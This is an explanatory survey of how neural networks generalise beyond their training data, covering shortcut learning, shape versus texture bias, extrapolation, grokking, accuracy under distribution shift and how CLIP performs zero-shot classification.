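The intended rule is not always the simplest. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made images with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. Every image in one class paired a 0 with a car, and every image in the other paired a 1 with a truck, so a network could classify them using either half, or both. Accuracy fell to about chance when the researchers replaced the digits at random, but hardly changed when they did the same to the vehicles. The networks had learned to tell 0 from 1, which is easier, and did not use the photographs.

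Shortcuts can also arise because they carry real information, as the ink marks around skin lesions did. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1% at each of the other two, so knowing where an image came from helped predict the diagnosis.

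They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random patient with pneumonia than to a random patient without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 0.861 on the NIH and Mount Sinai test. The networks could have used this information, since they could tell NIH images from Mount Sinai ones with over 99.9% accuracy. One clue to the hospital was the metal markers that technicians place on the patient to show left and right.

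To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues selected images so that the two training hospitals differed only in how common pneumonia was. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on test images from the training hospitals. When the rates differed tenfold, its score rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that the difference in disease rates caused the problem. Knowing the hospital really did help with in-distribution prediction, so simplicity bias need not be to blame.

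DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported similar shortcuts in 2021 in networks meant to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays.

### Shape and texture

For ordinary photographs, the shortcut may be texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) tested people and networks on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People nearly always identified the picture by its shape, while standard networks usually went by texture. The paper's explanation was that texture alone could in principle be enough to classify ImageNet, so training did not require the networks to learn more.

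Texture is also easier to pick up than shape. In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte pointed out that far more pixels carry information about an object's texture than about its outline, and that a network's first layers detect local features such as lines and edges.

The 2018 experiments also showed that changing the training data could change the preference. The researchers repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for identifying the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures followed shape in 81% of its correct answers, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs.

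Newer networks remain well behind people. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in May 2026, tested five top-performing networks on objects that had the texture of something else and no shading to show their depth. The networks named the object by its shape in 35% of trials and by its texture in 27%, so they chose shape slightly more often than texture, unlike the networks of 2018. People who had to name the shape were right in 87% of trials. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers told people which property to judge but did not tell the networks. However, even if both kinds of answer count as correct, the networks were right in only 61% of trials.

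In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a much broader comparison in the journal *iScience*. As Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports, they tested people and more than 200 networks, with a wide range of designs and training methods, on 240 images from 48 everyday categories. They altered the images to separate the available clues:

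- **Silhouettes** were solid black, so they kept the outline and lost everything inside it.
- **Texture images** showed, for example, a patch of fur with no outline.
- **Tiled images** were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept its internal details but destroyed the overall shape.

None of the more than 200 networks matched the human pattern of results across all conditions. The networks consistently did worse than people when only the overall silhouette could identify the object. These results therefore don't depend on one network design.

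It is less clear whether the cause lies in the networks or in their training. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, calls the gap structural rather than a matter of data or scale. But nearly all image networks learn from photographs in which shape and texture go together, so comparing many of them does not separate these explanations. Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception*, separated them for faces by changing the training data. Networks fine-tuned on face photographs could barely recognise faces from their geometry alone, while networks fine-tuned only on textureless faces readily recognised textured ones. This suggests that, at least for faces, networks can learn shape if the training data contain no other cue.

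### Far from the training data

Far enough from the training examples, a ReLU network is simple in a specific sense, because its output changes linearly as the input moves in a fixed direction. The network computes a function made of flat pieces joined at kinks. With a single input $x$, each unit in the first layer computes $\max(0, ux + c)$ and has its kink at $x = -c/u$. Deeper layers can add more kinks, but the total is finite. An input that keeps moving in one direction therefore passes a last kink, and beyond it the output is exactly linear.

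This alone does not determine how soon the straight line begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the function learned by a very wide two-layer network trained by gradient descent quickly approaches a straight line along every ray from the origin. In their experiments, ordinary ReLU networks were often nearly linear just outside the training range.

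Suppose a network learns $f(x) = x^2$ from examples between $-1$ and $1$. At $x = 1$, the curve has height 1 and slope 2. If the network fits the curve well and continues with the same slope beyond that point, it predicts $1 + 2(x - 1) = 2x - 1$, and its error is $(x-1)^2$.

| $x$ | True value, $x^2$ | Straight continuation, $2x - 1$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2 | 0.25 |
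| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 | 81 |

The exact prediction depends on the last few kinks. If the final piece runs from 0.5 to 1, for example, its slope is 1.5 and the network predicts 4 at $x = 3$. More examples between $-1$ and 1 would bring the prediction closer to 5, but it would not reach 9.

The same theory shows that if the true function is linear and the training examples surround the origin in every direction, the trained network approaches the true function everywhere, including outside the training range. Engineers can sometimes make the function the network has to learn linear by building the non-linear part of a problem into the inputs or the architecture. For example, if the output is proportional to $x^2$, a network given $x^2$ as an input only has to learn a straight line. But engineers need to know the right non-linear function in advance.

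The cat-and-dog network turns a raw score $s$ into a probability of "dog", $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A score of 2 gives a probability of 88%. If the score rises in a straight line along a ray and reaches 20, the probability is above 99.9999%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that ReLU classifiers become almost certain of some answer far along nearly every ray, even though the inputs that far out look like nothing in training.

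In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found nearly the opposite on more realistic data. They tested networks on images that became steadily less like the training images, for example through added noise or blur. The outputs often drifted towards a constant, usually close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the share of each class in the training data. If 70% of the training pictures showed dogs, the predicted probability of "dog" for a badly degraded picture would drift towards 70%. For a network trained with squared error to predict a number, the guess is the average target value in the training data.

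Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the size of the signals inside the network. Each layer's weights respond strongly to patterns common in the training data. Unfamiliar images contain fewer of these patterns, so the signals shrink from layer to layer. The constants the network adds at each layer then come to dominate its output.

The two results concern different ways of leaving the training data. Moving along a ray multiplies every pixel value, which strengthens the familiar patterns, but a real image can't go far in that direction because pixel values have a maximum. Noise and blur keep pixel values in their usual range but remove the patterns. The drift toward a constant guess is useful because a network can learn to abstain when its output is close to that guess. It doesn't protect against shortcuts, where familiar patterns point to the wrong answer, as when a cat with elephant skin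 produces a strong signal for "elephant".

### Finding the general rule late

The solution also depends on how long training lasts. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic, such as division modulo 97, in which the numbers wrap around after 96. A network trained on half of that table got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half remained poor at that point, and became nearly perfect only after almost a million steps. The researchers called this delayed improvement grokking.

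Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. It added numbers modulo 113 after training on 30% of all pairs. They found that it represented each number as angles on a circle and added two numbers by combining their angles, using the identity

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

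The network first memorised its training examples. It then developed the circular method gradually over thousands of steps, while test accuracy barely changed. Test accuracy jumped only when the network lost its memorised answers.

Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, helps explain why the network switched to the general method. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that memorising more examples requires larger weights, whereas the general method needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Above some critical number of examples, the general method needs smaller weights than memorising, and weight decay slowly moves the network towards it. From this they predicted a new effect and confirmed it in experiments: a network that has grokked goes back to memorising if it continues training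 on too few examples. Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, however, because other experiments have produced grokking without it.

Grokking therefore shows that a network can reach the same training accuracy with two different solutions, and that the number of examples and the length of training affect which one it ends up using. It is weaker evidence about OOD generalisation, because the test pairs were a random sample from the same table as the training pairs, and the circular method does not work for a symbol that never appeared in training.

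### Whether a theory is coming

These findings are separate patterns, established mostly for small or very wide networks, and researchers disagree about whether a single theory will explain them. Simon and colleagues argue that such a theory is emerging. They call it "learning mechanics" because it would describe how training changes a network's weights, much as classical mechanics describes how forces move objects. They want it to start from the basic equations of training and make numerical predictions that experiments can check. They expect it to fail for some small or specially constructed networks.

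Their case rests partly on examples where simple mathematics already works. Suppose the loss near its lowest point is $\frac{1}{2}sw^2$, where $w$ is a weight and $s$ is the curvature. A training step of size $\eta$ changes $w$ to $(1 - \eta s)w$, so $w$ grows without limit if $s$ is above $2/\eta$. In real networks trained on the whole dataset at each step, the curvature rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays there. Theorists have largely explained why the curvature stays near this value instead of training becoming unstable. Related work on how networks change with width lets engineers choose the step size on a small model and use it for a large one.

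Different networks often find similar solutions, and this is the evidence most relevant to unfamiliar inputs. Simon and colleagues cite diffusion models with quite different architectures that generate nearly identical images from the same random noise. Theorists have accurately predicted some of what such models generate by assuming only that the models work locally and adapt to the geometry of their data. If most successful networks share an inductive bias, a theory of that bias could cover all of them. But the extent of the similarity is uncertain. Simon and colleagues acknowledge 2026 work showing that the apparent convergence of internal representations depends heavily on how one measures it.

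They also list as an open question whether deep learning minimises some notion of a function's complexity. This is a large gap for OOD generalisation because Ge and colleagues' theorem requires a measure $R$, and the candidates in this section (frequency, degree, compressed length and size of weights) can rank the same two functions differently.

Critics of learning mechanics accept that some theory of training is likely but doubt that it will explain much. They say it has mostly explained facts that researchers already knew. Its main practical success, the rules for choosing step sizes, could also have come from experiments or rough calculations, they argue. They also object that it deals with average quantities, so it would not reveal which method a particular network has learned. This last objection matters most here because two networks with the same average loss can follow different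 rules on unfamiliar inputs, as Yang and Park's 278 transformers did.

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, addresses the choice between solutions more directly. It considers how much of the space of possible weights gives a loss close to the minimum. For a group of similar solutions with average training loss $L$, this leads to a score of approximately

$$nL + c\ln n,$$

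where $n$ is the number of examples and $c$ is the learning coefficient. A solution has a low $c$ if its weights can change in many ways with little effect on the loss. The theory considers networks drawn at random, with those that fit the data better being more likely, and in such a draw the group with the lowest score is by far the most common.

For example, suppose two groups of solutions fit equally well and have learning coefficients of 10 and 12. With 50,000 examples, the first group is more common by a factor of about $50{,}000^2$, or 2.5 billion. Suppose instead that the second group's loss is lower by 0.001 per example. With 10,000 examples, its advantage in fit is 10 and its extra penalty for complexity is about 18, so the first group is still more common. With 50,000 examples, the advantage is 50 and the penalty about 22, so the second group is more common. The theory therefore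 predicts sudden switches between solutions as data accumulate.

In the red-pixel case, the two rules fit equally well, so the one with the lower learning coefficient should be favoured however many photographs there are. This would predict how networks behave on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers could test it by training some networks to follow the XOR rule, much as Ge and colleagues built networks that failed outside their training data. They could then estimate both coefficients using only red-pixel photographs, and check whether ordinary training finds the rule with the lower one.

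The main doubt is whether the theory describes ordinary training. Its theorems are about networks drawn at random, whereas gradient descent follows a single path from its starting point and may stop at a solution with a worse score. Grokking networks spend most of their training at such a solution. The learning coefficient of a large network is also hard to estimate, and estimates rely on approximations.

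Yang and Park's transformers would be a good test of both programmes. Learning mechanics would have to predict the spread of accuracy on mixed questions from only the data, the architecture and the training settings. Singular learning theory would have to identify the successful models from their learning coefficients before anyone tested them on mixed questions.

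## What measurements on shifted images show

Researchers have measured the accuracy of thousands of image classifiers on data unlike their training data, but no theory yet predicts it. For many pairs of datasets, a classifier's in-distribution accuracy closely predicts its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, even when the OOD accuracy is much lower. For other pairs the relationship is weak or even reversed, and nobody has a reliable way to identify these pairs in advance.

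### Two rebuilt test sets

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same test sets for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the originals and labelled them using the original instructions. For ImageNet, they gathered Flickr photographs uploaded around the same time as the originals and paid online workers to pick out those that showed the right object. They kept 10,000 of these, which make up the test set known as ImageNet-V2.

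Every classifier did worse on the new images:

| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet with 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10, older method (random features) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet with 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
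| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and a straight line fitted the relationship between original and new accuracy well. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy was about 1.69 times the original accuracy minus 72.7 percentage points. On ImageNet, it was about 1.11 times the original minus 20.2 percentage points.

Recht and colleagues tested several explanations for the drop. Sampling error was too small to explain it, since 10,000 images measure accuracy to within about one point. The results also count against tuning to the old test images as the cause. If that were the cause, the most recent networks should have lost the most, because they had benefited from the most tuning. But both slopes are above 1, so each point gained on the old images came with a gain of more than a point on the new ones. This doesn't exclude a kind of over-tuning that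 adds the same amount to every network's drop.

The best remaining explanation was a slight difference between the images. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of photographs, and checked that all the labels were correct. The versions differed in how often workers had selected the photographs as examples of their class:

| Average share of workers who selected each photograph | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
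|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

The drop therefore depends heavily on a detail of how people choose the images. The headline results use the 73% version because that rate is close to the 71% at which workers selected the original photographs. The match was imperfect, though. Only ten or so workers judged each photograph, and some poor photographs would have scored well by luck, so the new set may have been harder than its score suggested.

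### Accuracy on the line

A straight line fitted to percentages can predict impossible accuracies. The CIFAR-10 formula, for example, predicts a new accuracy of −5% for a classifier with an original accuracy of 40%. Researchers therefore convert accuracies to the probit scale. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The probit of an accuracy $a$, written $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, is the value of $z$ for which $\Phi(z) = a$. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% has a probit of 1 and 97.7% has a probit of 2. On this scale, an increase from 84.1% to 97.7% is as large as one from 50% to 84.1%.

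Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that many classifiers closely follow

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P) + v,$$

where $\text{acc}_P$ is accuracy on the training distribution, $\text{acc}_Q$ is accuracy on the test distribution, and $u$ and $v$ are constants for that pair of distributions. They trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from modern networks to nearest-neighbour classifiers, which simply copy the labels of the most similar training images.

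Some of their data came from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten real-world datasets. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, with both accuracies on the probit scale.

| Training data | OOD test data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
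| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 (WILDS) | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife camera photographs (WILDS) | Other cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife camera photographs (WILDS) | Other cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

Training for longer, or on anything from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10, moved models along the line relating in-distribution to OOD accuracy, but not off it. Bounds based on divergence between distributions do not predict this pattern, since they can predict OOD accuracy precisely only if it is nearly equal to in-distribution accuracy. In-distribution accuracy still predicted OOD accuracy here, though the two often differed by ten points or more. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that the rate at which pairs of networks agree often follows the same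 line, which makes it possible to estimate OOD accuracy without labels.

### Effective robustness

If better classifiers also lose less accuracy under a shift, the size of the drop is a poor measure of robustness. In 2020 Taori and colleagues proposed comparing each model with the line instead. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_Q(f) - \Phi\left(u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P(f)) + v\right),$$

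where $u$ and $v$ come from models trained only on the training distribution.

Suppose $u = 1$ and $v = -0.5$. Model A is 84.1% accurate in-distribution and 70% accurate under the shift. Its in-distribution probit is 1, so the line predicts a probit of 0.5, or 69.1% accuracy, under the shift. Model A's effective robustness is therefore about 1 point. Model B has accuracies of 69.1% and 62%. The line predicts 50%, so its effective robustness is 12 points. Model B is much more robust than its in-distribution accuracy predicts, but model A is still the better choice for the shifted data. A third model that went from 97.7% to 93.3% would have a smaller drop than either, but no effective robustness.

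Pretraining on other data sometimes produces effective robustness. Miller and colleagues found that fine-tuning networks pretrained on ImageNet improved accuracy on both the original and shifted images for CIFAR-10 and the satellite data, but the networks stayed on the usual line. On the wildlife photographs, the pretrained networks followed a different line. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 images without any training on CIFAR-10 also left the usual line, as did OpenAI's CLIP to a lesser extent. The ImageNet networks had a smaller gap in accuracy between the old and new images, but still did worse on the new ones. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10, and part from the new images being harder for current methods.

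Andreassen and colleagues found in 2021 that pretrained models lie above the line early in fine-tuning but return to it by the end.

### Attempts to explain the line

Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty $\tau$, each classifier has a skill $s$, and the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy is

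$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

On the probit scale this is a straight-line function of skill, so the probits of any two test sets are also related by a straight line. Suppose both test sets have a variance of 3, and their mean difficulties are 0 and 1. A classifier with a skill of 2 then has probits of 1 and 0.5, or accuracies of 84.1% and 69.1%. Every other classifier's probit also falls by 0.5, which gives the line used for models A and B.

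This explanation assumes that a single number describes each classifier and that the same images are hard for all classifiers. A related explanation by Mania and Sra (2020) assumes that a less accurate model is rarely right where a more accurate one is wrong, and that each example is about equally likely in both distributions.

Miller and colleagues instead derived the line from an assumption about the shift. Their data have two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The inputs in each class form a round cloud in $d$ dimensions, with its centre at $y\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift moves the centres to $y(\alpha\boldsymbol{\mu} + \beta\boldsymbol{\Delta})$, where $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ is a random direction, and multiplies the standard deviation by $\gamma$. For a linear classifier whose weights form a vector $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ of length 1,

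$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta}.$$

The last term measures how far the classifier departs from the line. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen independently of it, so the term is tiny. With 12,288 inputs, $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = \sigma = 1$, it is less than 0.013 with 95% probability.

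The result requires a shift unrelated to what the classifiers learned. A shift that reverses a shortcut violates this assumption because it lies along a direction that the classifiers use. The linear relationship can also fail if the clouds change shape, and Miller and colleagues confirmed this on real images. $R^2$ was only 0.44 when they added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images, but 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images.

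### Datasets where the line fails

Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset, contains tissue images from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. Miller and colleagues tested networks on a hospital absent from training and found no precise linear relation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital. Among networks with 95% in-distribution accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

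In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can even move in opposite directions. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Teney, Lin and colleagues retrained the last layer of ten networks on Camelyon17 for one to ten passes through the training data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse at the new hospital. The differences in in-distribution accuracy were small, so they also trained versions that had to rely on different features from one another. These versions covered a wider range of in-distribution accuracy, and the inverse pattern became much clearer.

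Earlier studies could easily have missed the inverse pattern, which disappeared when Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions with ten passes of training. They found inverse patterns in four of five other datasets. One is Waterbirds, where the result is unsurprising because the designers deliberately reversed the link between birds and backgrounds. Another consists of research abstracts from different periods, which is better evidence that the problem occurs naturally.

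A positive trend across a whole test set can also hide a negative trend in part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched each OOD test set for examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. On 71,433 chest X-rays from a hospital system absent from training, the correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of them it was −0.60, so the positive overall trend came from the remaining 23%. Such subsets made up about half of a set of online comments, but only 6% of the sketches in PACS.

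A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, but Salaudeen and colleagues checked the subsets on models they had not used in the search. The pattern held even when those models had quite different architectures. On the images that models most often got wrong, the correlation was near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. It is less clear which shortcuts were responsible, though the X-ray subset contained more patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs.

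### Whether these benchmarks test for shortcuts

Some researchers took the line as evidence that shortcuts rarely matter in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks are flawed. A benchmark can show the benefit of avoiding a shortcut only if using the shortcut lowers OOD accuracy, and in that case in-distribution and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation.

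Suppose again that the background of a picture predicts its label correctly 90% of the time in training, while the animal's shape does so 75% of the time everywhere. If the background is still right 85% of the time in the shifted test images, a network that uses only the background beats one that uses only the shape on both the original and the shifted images, so the benchmark rewards the shortcut. If the background is right only 30% of the time in the shifted images, the network that uses shape does better on them, and the benchmark can identify methods that avoid the shortcut.

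*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) found the same dependence in a simulation. A model using every feature beat one using only the feature that causes the outcome, until the researchers reversed the relationship between the other features and the outcome. Nastl and Hardt had found in 2024 that using all the features worked better on real datasets, but such changes were minimal in those datasets.

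Medical images show why the choice of benchmark matters. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a network meant to detect collapsed lungs that had instead learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. It could therefore miss patients who had not yet been treated. The article also reports that many of the image datasets in WILDS and in DomainBed, the benchmark on which invariant risk minimisation failed to beat ordinary training, show accuracy on the line.

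Those benchmarks still measure how well models perform on the particular shifts in them, but a good score is weak evidence that a model doesn't rely on shortcuts.

### Plain training and specialised methods

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed because earlier comparisons had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing the final model. The way the final model is chosen matters because researchers can make their own method look better by tuning its settings more carefully than those of its rivals. They used DomainBed to compare nine methods on seven datasets under the same three selection rules. Plain training, carefully implemented, matched the best published results. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation.

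The results on WILDS were similar. Large gaps between in-distribution and OOD accuracy remained, even for methods that did well on artificial shifts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues note that no specialised method has consistently beaten plain training on either benchmark.

These findings partly reflect how researchers choose models. They commonly keep the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. Teney and colleagues object that this discards any model that sacrifices some in-distribution accuracy to do better elsewhere. On a dataset where OOD accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises, researchers who compare models this way cannot find the best OOD models, whichever method produced them.

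Pretraining makes the results harder to interpret. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of the task does not address pretrained weights. For example, a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned from photographs, so they are not really a new environment for it. The problem is greater for models trained on much of the web. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns that their training data may include the test environments.

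Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they tested pretrained vision-language models zero-shot. Even on the subsets chosen for their inverse trends, the models' accuracy correlated positively with their accuracy on the original in-distribution images, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. They do not take this as evidence of robustness. The models were not trained specifically on either set of images, so both sets may have been unfamiliar, or pretraining may have included both, and in either case the test does not compare familiar images with unfamiliar ones.

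Newer benchmarks have tried to standardise more of the comparison. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* compares nine methods that combine several kinds of input, using the same underlying networks, data splits and selection rule. It also tests them with corrupted or missing inputs, which earlier evaluations of such methods left out.

### Which regularities extend to new data

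The line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is most reliable when the two distributions and the general training method stay fixed. On CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt versions, it held for classifiers as different as nearest neighbours and deep networks, and for training sets of very different sizes. It is reasonable to use such a line to predict the OOD accuracy of another network trained on the same data. Models should also keep their ranking on other test sets that closely copy an original.

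Extending the line to a new test distribution is much riskier. The constants $u$ and $v$ differ between pairs of datasets, and estimating them directly takes labelled examples from the new distribution. There may also be no line at all. Teney and colleagues suggest that mild shifts give a positive trend, larger ones give no clear trend or an inverse one, and the most severe leave every model with low accuracy. This ordering is plausible but informal, and they acknowledge that we cannot know in advance where a task falls on it.

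The pattern also depends on which models researchers compare. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found no precise trend, and Teney and colleagues found inverse trends within individual networks. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, however, found a positive correlation across 944 models on the same dataset.

The size of the accuracy drop depends on the test set, since a different rule for choosing photographs turned a loss of 12 points on ImageNet into a gain of 2. The success of plain training in DomainBed also depends partly on the benchmark's datasets. Where models' in-distribution and OOD accuracies fall along a rising line, the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy usually has the highest OOD accuracy too. Plain training already aims for high in-distribution accuracy, so a specialised method could win only through effective robustness, meaning higher OOD accuracy than the line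 predicts. The DomainBed result therefore gives little reason to expect plain training to do well at a hospital where a shortcut has stopped working.

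## How zero-shot classification works and what theory says of it

A zero-shot image classifier has no labelled examples of its task, so it needs another way to connect pictures with class names. OpenAI's CLIP learned this connection from text accompanying images on the web, and it lost much less accuracy under distribution shift than earlier classifiers. Experiments suggest this robustness comes mainly from CLIP's training data. Several theories explain why captions can replace labels, but they assume the pretraining data suit the task.

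### How CLIP learns from captions

For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs. To cover many subjects, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each.

CLIP has two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a text encoder turns text into an embedding of the same length. CLIP rescales every embedding to length 1, then compares two embeddings by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the results. The total is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

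Each training step uses a batch of $N = 32{,}768$ pairs. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between image $i$ and text $j$, and let $c$ be a scale that training adjusts, up to a maximum of 100. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{c s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{c s_{ij}}} + \ln\frac{e^{c s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{c s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability CLIP assigns to the right text for image $i$, and the second is the probability it assigns to the right image for text $i$. Guessing at random gives a loss of $\ln 32{,}768$, about 10.4. Training lowers the loss by making real pairs more similar than the roughly one billion wrong combinations in the batch. This is called a contrastive loss.

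Radford and colleagues had first trained a network to predict captions word by word, which is hard because many different captions could suit the same picture. It learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler network that ignored word order. Training the simpler network with the contrastive loss made it learn four times as fast as before.

### One prediction, step by step

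To classify a picture, a user writes a prompt for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", "A photo of a cat" and "A photo of a horse". CLIP computes the embeddings of the picture and the three prompts. Suppose the similarities are 0.28, 0.26 and 0.20. With a scale of 100, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{100 s_k}}{\sum_j e^{100 s_j}}.$$

The exponents are 28, 26 and 20. Dividing everything by $e^{28}$ leaves 1, $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ and $e^{-8} \approx 0.0003$, which add up to about 1.136. The probabilities are therefore about 88% for "dog", 12% for "cat" and 0.03% for "horse". With a scale of 1 they would be about 34%, 34% and 32%. The scale affects how confident the prediction is, but the predicted class is always the one with the highest similarity.

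Zero-shot classification changes none of CLIP's weights. The prompts' embeddings serve as the weights of a new final layer, so a user can change the classifier by changing the prompts. Radford and colleagues point out that each training batch already resembles a classification task with 32,768 classes and one picture per class.

The wording of the prompts affects accuracy. ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the machine, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. Captions are also rarely a single word. Putting "A photo of a" before the class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different prompts per class raised it by another 3.5 points.

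A prompt can also be less ambiguous than an example. One labelled photograph of a dog on a lawn fits the rules "dog", "grass" and "animal outdoors" equally well, whereas the word "dog" specifies the intended one. This may be why zero-shot CLIP did as well, on average, as a classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings with four labelled examples per class.

### What CLIP achieved

CLIP classified 76.2% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, compared with 11.5% for Visual N-Grams, a zero-shot system from 2017. CLIP's accuracy matched that of the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs. The comparison with Visual N-Grams is weak evidence of which method is better, because CLIP was trained on ten times as much data, probably with over 1,000 times as much computation.

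On 16 of 27 datasets, zero-shot CLIP beat a supervised classifier trained on ResNet-50's features. It was weak at counting objects and at detecting tumours in tissue images, and close to random at judging the distance to the nearest car. On MNIST's handwritten digits it reached only 88% accuracy, less than a simple classifier trained on the raw pixels. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images that resembled MNIST digits. They concluded that CLIP mostly avoids the problem of OOD generalisation by training on so much varied data that most test images are no longer unusual.

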